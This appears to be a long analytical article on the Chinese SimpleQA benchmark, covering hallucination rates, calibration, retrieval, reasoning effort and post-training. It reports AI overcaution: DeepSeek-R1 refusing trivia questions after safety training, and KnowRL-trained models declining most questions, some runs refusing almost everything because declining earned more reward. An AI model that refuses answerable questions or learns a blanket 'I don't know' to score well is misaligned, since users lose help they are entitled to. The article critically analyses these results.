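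With *p* = 3, every model scores below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining all 3,000 questions. A model reaches zero only if at least 75% of the answers it gives are right. o1-preview came closest, at 72.7%.

The new order depends on *p*. With *p* = 1, Claude would be fifth, and it passes GLM-4-Plus only when *p* exceeds about 1.7. The models also were not told about any penalty, so the ranking describes their default behaviour.

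### Stated confidence

To decline the right questions, a model needs some idea of which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Chinese SimpleQA tested this by asking models for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, o1-preview was better than o1-mini, and calibration improved with size among four Qwen2.5 models. All the models were overconfident when they reported more than 50% confidence.

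The larger models' better calibration may partly come from knowing more facts. If GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had both reported 90% confidence in every answer, GPT-4o, which is right about 59% of the time, would have been overconfident by 31 points, and GPT-4o mini, at 38%, by 52. GPT-4o would look better calibrated even though neither model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. He and colleagues plot the results but give no figure for calibration error, so it's hard to say how large the advantage was or how much of it came from knowing more facts.

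Nor did better calibration make GPT-4o noticeably more cautious. Like GPT-4o mini, it answered almost every question.

### Scores in 2026

Models have improved a lot since then. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested its new models and several competing models for its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table shows their correct rates on Chinese SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned English set of 1,000 questions. All the models ran with extended reasoning.

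| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.4 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.9 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.9 | 36.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.0 | 38.1 |

The lowest Chinese score in the table is 11 points above o1-preview's 2024 score. Some of the increase may not reflect new knowledge. A different grader could account for several points, and the questions and answers have been on GitHub since 2024, so later models may have seen them in training.

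The Chinese set now separates the leading models less well than the English one. The scores of seven models span 11 points in Chinese and over 41 in English. In Chinese, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the gaps among the bottom four models are within the sampling error. This may be partly because the English set had a stricter difficulty filter. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, while a Chinese question could stay if even one filter model got it wrong.

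Chinese models still do relatively better in Chinese. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 9 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in English but level with it in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last in English and third in Chinese, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4.

Some Chinese models released in 2025 already scored above 70. The aggregator site Wizwand, in *Chinese Language Understanding on C-SimpleQA*, lists 77.6 for Kimi K2, 70.9 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 70.1 for GLM-4.5. These are base models, which have not had post-training, so their scores aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's.

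### What the correct rate leaves out

DeepSeek reports only the correct rate, as developers usually do. The other responses could be errors, refusals or a mix of both. GPT-5.4 got 76.8% right, so its incorrect rate could be from 0 to 23.2%. Its F-score could be from 76.8 to 86.9, and with *p* = 3 it could score from 7 to 77 points per 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost the same correct rate, and DeepSeek's table doesn't show which of the two gives fewer incorrect answers.

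Haas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%. But Gemini attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude 35.5%. On the questions they attempted, their accuracy was similar, at 55.9% and 54.1%. Gemini gave a wrong answer to about 44% of all questions and Claude to about 16%. The correct rates alone would make Claude seem much less reliable, when the main difference was how often each model answered.

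### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports errors separately from refusals. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025), consists of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. At its release, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of missed questions that a model answered wrongly, the same measure used above for the 2024 models. The rate can change quickly from one version to the next. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini's rate fell by 38 points in the next version, to about 50%.

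An updated set of 3,000 questions followed in October 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, with 54 points to Fable's 46. The net score works like the penalty score with *p* = 1.

Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Carbon must have answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. Fable gave more correct answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

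A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, since a model could get 0% by never answering. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but didn't make the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis therefore counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability, and gives accuracy twice as much weight.

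## What experiments that change one factor show

Models from different companies differ in size, training text and post-training, so a gap between their scores has many possible causes. An experiment can narrow these down by changing one thing about a model or its prompt and keeping the rest the same. Some experiments on Chinese SimpleQA come close to this, while others change two or three things together.

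### Adding search results

With retrieval, a search system looks up each question and adds the text it finds to the prompt. He et al. built such a system on Google search and tested seven models with and without it. They instructed the models to rely on the search results if relevant and otherwise on their own knowledge. They repeated the test on six of the models with Baidu, the Chinese search engine.

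| Model | F-score alone | F-score with Google | Wrong alone (%) | Wrong with Google (%) | Wrong with Baidu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8 | 79.3 | 61.5 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.2 | 79.4 | 44.5 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.1 | 79.3 | 50.1 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 16.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.3 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 20.9 | 26.4 |

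Adding search results shrank the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-3B from 42.4 points to 9.3. With search results, the 3B model scored 72.5, higher than o1-preview's 67.9 without them. The 3B model must therefore interpret most of the questions correctly, and most of its errors without search come from missing facts.

The benchmark favors retrieval, though. While building the dataset, the team removed questions whose Google search results conflicted or failed to support the reference answer. The retrieval experiment also used Google, so it tested retrieval on questions already filtered for useful search results. Users' questions aren't filtered this way, so the gain for them is probably smaller.

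Even under these conditions, GPT-4o got 13% of the questions wrong and Qwen2.5-3B got 21% wrong. GPT-4o had confirmed the reference answers from search results, but confirming an answer is easier than finding it among several pages of text. Search results also change over time, and some of the reference answers may be wrong. The published figures don't separate these causes.

Retrieval also seems to have made GPT-4o more cautious. With Baidu search, it declined 5.7% of the questions, up from 1.4% without search, even though it failed to answer only half as many correctly. Wrong answers fell from 97% of those failures to 73%, and the rest were questions it declined. The Google results are harder to interpret because the percentages for correct, incorrect and not attempted add up to only 93–96%, so the not-attempted rates are probably too low.

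He and colleagues attribute the lower F-scores with Baidu to noisier search results, which hurt small models most. All six models gave more wrong answers with Baidu. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B also gave 0.8 and 2.6 points more correct answers, so Baidu's results weren't simply worse for them.

### Adding answer options

Multiple-choice options also give a model information it might not have recalled. Qwen-Max answered 84.9% of a set of C-Eval questions correctly with options and 66.8% without them. The paper reports that the set had 300 questions, but the percentages are consistent with 331 rather than 300.

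Some of the difference comes from lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks one of four options at random for the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, Qwen-Max's score of 84.9% means it knew about 80% of the answers, so guessing accounts for only 5 of the 18 points it lost, compared with 17 of the 28 that ChatGLM3-6B lost. The rest could come from recognising the right option or ruling out wrong ones. The models may also have seen the original C-Eval questions, including the options, in their training text.

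Removing the options also changed the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B ranked second of nine models with options, at 75.2%, and fifth without them, at 54.4%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost only 10 points and rose from fourth to second.

The team also shuffled the options, which changed scores by less than 3 points in either direction. The team thinks some of these changes show that models favour certain positions in the list. But with about 300 questions, the margin of error on a single score is around 5 points, so the changes could be due to chance.

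### Asking the model to reason

Reasoning before answering helps models a lot in mathematics, where they can work out each step from the last. It is less obvious whether it helps with isolated facts, such as a sculptor's name, which they can't work out by logic.

In 2024, He et al. tested two reasoning prompts on four Alibaba models. One, "recall and answer", raised F-scores by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The other, "step by step", changed them by −2.3 to +0.6 points, and the two largest models did slightly worse with it. Each of these changes is within the sampling error for a single model, although "recall and answer" raised the scores of all four.

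DeepSeek's 2026 models, which the company trained to reason at length, gained more. *DeepSeek-V4* gives results for each model without reasoning, with high reasoning effort and with maximum effort. The last column shows scores on a mathematics contest for comparison.

| Model and mode | Chinese SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified (English) | HMMT February 2026 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, no reasoning | 71.5 | 23.1 | 40.8 |
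| Flash, high | 73.2 | 28.9 | 91.9 |
| Flash, maximum | 78.9 | 34.1 | 94.8 |
| Pro, no reasoning | 75.8 | 45.0 | 31.7 |
| Pro, high | 77.7 | 46.2 | 94.0 |
| Pro, maximum | 84.4 | 57.9 | 95.2 |

High reasoning effort more than doubled the maths scores but added less than 2 points on Chinese SimpleQA, which is within the sampling error. Maximum effort added another 6 or 7 points. At that setting, the small Flash model scored 78.9, compared with 75.8 for the much larger Pro model without reasoning. On the English set, Flash still scored 11 points below Pro at the same settings, so reasoning made up for the smaller size only on the easier benchmark.

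DeepSeek's modes differ in more than the amount of reasoning. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for them, with different length penalties and context windows, and then merged what those models had learned into one model. In the tests, the modes had limits of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens (pieces of text). The maximum-effort mode also adds an instruction to leave no assumption unchecked. Any of these differences could affect factual answers.

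The scores also don't show why maximum effort helps. Longer reasoning may bring up related facts that lead to the answer, or let the model compare several candidates and drop the implausible ones. It may also make the model attempt questions it would otherwise decline, which would raise the correct rate, the only figure DeepSeek reports, even if recall did not improve.

### Asking the same question many times

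Another way to use more computation is to ask the same question repeatedly. He and colleagues had models answer 50 of the questions 100 times each and plotted the accuracy of the best answer against the number of tries. Accuracy rose for every model and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that such tests can probe the limits of a model's knowledge.

The paper doesn't explain how the best answer was chosen, so it's unclear how much the ceiling means. If a question counted as solved when any of the 100 answers was right, more answers could only raise accuracy, and lucky guesses would count. A model with a 2% chance of guessing the right answer on each try has an 87% chance of getting it at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The ceiling would then overstate what the model knows, and a user who saw all 100 answers still wouldn't know which to believe. With only 50 questions,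 the margin of error is also up to 14 percentage points.

### Base models and their assistant versions

The experiments so far were meant to leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Post-training might change it, so He and colleagues compared ten base models with the assistants that developers made from them.

| Model | Base F-score | Assistant F-score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 26.3 | 14.0 | −12.3 |
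| Baichuan2-13B | 30.3 | 21.8 | −8.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25.1 | 18.4 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.7 | 50.2 | −6.5 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 35.1 | 31.8 | −3.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 36.1 | 32.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3 | 17.3 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 48.2 | 47.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 25.4 | 25.0 | −0.4 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 25.3 | 25.7 | +0.4 |

Nine of the ten models scored lower after post-training, six of them by more than chance would explain. The paper calls this an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to be helpful and safe makes it lose some of its abilities.

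But the comparison changes the prompt too. A base model only continues text, so the researchers first showed it a few example questions with short, accurate answers. The assistants got their usual chat format without examples. Examples can help a model by showing how specific an answer should be, so a fairer test would have given them to the assistants as well. All ten pairs had this difference in prompts, yet the loss ranged from zero to 12 points. If the prompt explains all of the loss, the examples must have helped some base models far more than others.

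Declining more questions can't alone explain why the Qwen2.5-72B and Baichuan2-7B assistants score below their base models, though it could explain the small drop for DeepSeek-67B. This is a rough check from the published grades, and it assumes that the base models answered every question, so that their F-score equals their correct rate. The Qwen2.5-72B assistant got 48.4% right and declined 7.1%. Even if it had answered all the declined questions correctly, it would have reached only 55.5%, below the base model's 56.7%. The Baichuan2-7B assistant would have needed to get 63% of its declined questions right to match its base model, but it got only 16% right of those it attempted. The DeepSeek-67B assistant would have needed to get only 32% of its declined questions right.

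The worked examples and a real loss of recall remain as possible explanations. Post-training could do damage by fine-tuning a model on facts it never learned, which may teach it to state things it can't support. The FLAME method tries to avoid this by using the model's own answers as training examples for factual questions. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with FLAME and confirmed that it made biographies more accurate. But in a test of general helpfulness, the FLAME model won only 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained one, against 51.2% in the original FLAME paper, so the method may have made the model less helpful as well as more accurate.

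### DeepSeek-R1 and safety training

DeepSeek tracked one model's score through its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the company built in several stages from DeepSeek-V3's base model. Several of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

| Version | Training | Correct on Chinese SimpleQA (%) |
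|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a separate model | Base model plus reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 66.4 |
| R1, stage 1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of long reasoning examples | 58.8 |
| R1, stage 2 | Stage 1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 64.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | Base model fine-tuned afresh on 800,000 examples, including factual questions | 66.9 |
| R1, final | Stage 3 plus reinforcement learning with helpfulness and safety rewards | 63.7 |

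In the last step, the Chinese score fell by 3.2 points, while the English SimpleQA score rose from 24.9 to 30.1. If the training had damaged the model's factual knowledge in general, both scores should have fallen.

The January 2025 version of the report says that R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3, which got 68.0% right, mainly because R1 tended to refuse certain questions after safety training. It says R1's accuracy could be over 70% without that training. The corresponding passage in a later version omits this explanation.

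The explanation fits the scores moving in opposite directions in Chinese and English, but DeepSeek gives no refusal counts to support it. The 70% figure is higher than the score of any stage, so it must be an estimate or come from an unpublished run. If it is right, safety training lowered R1's score by more than 6 points, or about 190 questions.

That is a lot of refusals for a set of trivia questions. Without the company's external filter, R1 refused only 5.6% of the 1,120 questions in DeepSeek's own test, which covers discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. The refusals on Chinese SimpleQA may involve subjects outside that test, such as Chinese politics, which would explain why the English score didn't suffer. This is a guess, because DeepSeek doesn't identify the questions R1 refused.

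### Refusing is not admitting ignorance

Chinese SimpleQA grades both "I can't discuss this" and "I don't know" as not attempted. If a model can't produce the answer, "I don't know" gives the user accurate information about its limits. The user can't tell from a safety refusal whether the model could have produced the answer.

Counting safety refusals together with "I don't know" answers distorts the measures of both knowledge and honesty. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and says "I don't know" to 10%. Safety training then makes it refuse 6% that it used to get right. Its correct rate falls to 64% and its F-score from 73.7 to 69.6, although its knowledge hasn't changed. The share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right also falls, from 67% to 56%. This makes the model look more honest, even though it handles the questions it can't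 answer exactly as before.

A grader could distinguish most refusals from admissions of ignorance by their wording, but would miss cases where a model had learned to falsely say "I don't know" about a subject it was trained to avoid. It would help to check how a version from an earlier training stage answered the declined questions. If the earlier version reliably gave the right answer, the later version is unlikely to have declined because it didn't know.

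### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also train models to decline when they lack an answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *q* averages a reward of 3*q* − 1 when it answers, so answering is better than declining only if *q* is above two thirds. KnowRL also splits the model's reasoning into separate factual claims, checks them against a knowledge base and adds a reward for the share of claims it supports.

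The researchers tested the method on 300 Chinese SimpleQA questions, although most of the knowledge used in training was in English. These are the counts for Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, a small reasoning model, and for a version given ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 201 | 72 | 10.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52 | 212 | 36 | 18.4 |
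| KnowRL | 22 | 157 | 121 | 9.2 |

KnowRL cut wrong answers from 67% to 52%, a drop too large to be chance, but its F-score was slightly lower than the original model's. The fine-tuned version had the highest F-score, even though it gave more wrong answers than the original. If each wrong answer is penalized by one point, KnowRL ranks first instead of last, with −45 points per 100 questions, compared with −53 for the fine-tuned version and −58 for the original.

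The counts give little support to Ren and colleagues' interpretation that the model learned where its knowledge ends. KnowRL declined 49 more questions than the original model, with 44 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. If the original had withheld 49 of its answers at random, it would have lost about 43 wrong ones and 6 right ones, which is almost the same result. The model became more reluctant to answer in general, with no clear sign that it got better at choosing which questions to decline.

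A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did a little better. Its wrong answers fell from 205 to 175 and its correct answers rose from 18 to 20, which is only about four more correct answers than random withholding would have given.

Amatya and colleagues independently found a similar problem in English. When they ran the KnowRL model its developers released, it declined to answer most of the English SimpleQA questions. Its reported score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 largely because the metric leaves out refusals. They also trained the same Llama model with five factuality methods, including KnowRL, and none of the resulting models significantly beat the original on short factual questions.

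In some of the KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything. Under this reward, a weak model scores higher by refusing than by answering. Skywork was right on about 12% of the Chinese questions it attempted, so answering would earn it −0.64 points on average, while declining always earns 1. A model could instead learn which of its answers are likely to be right, but that is harder than learning to say "I don't know" every time.
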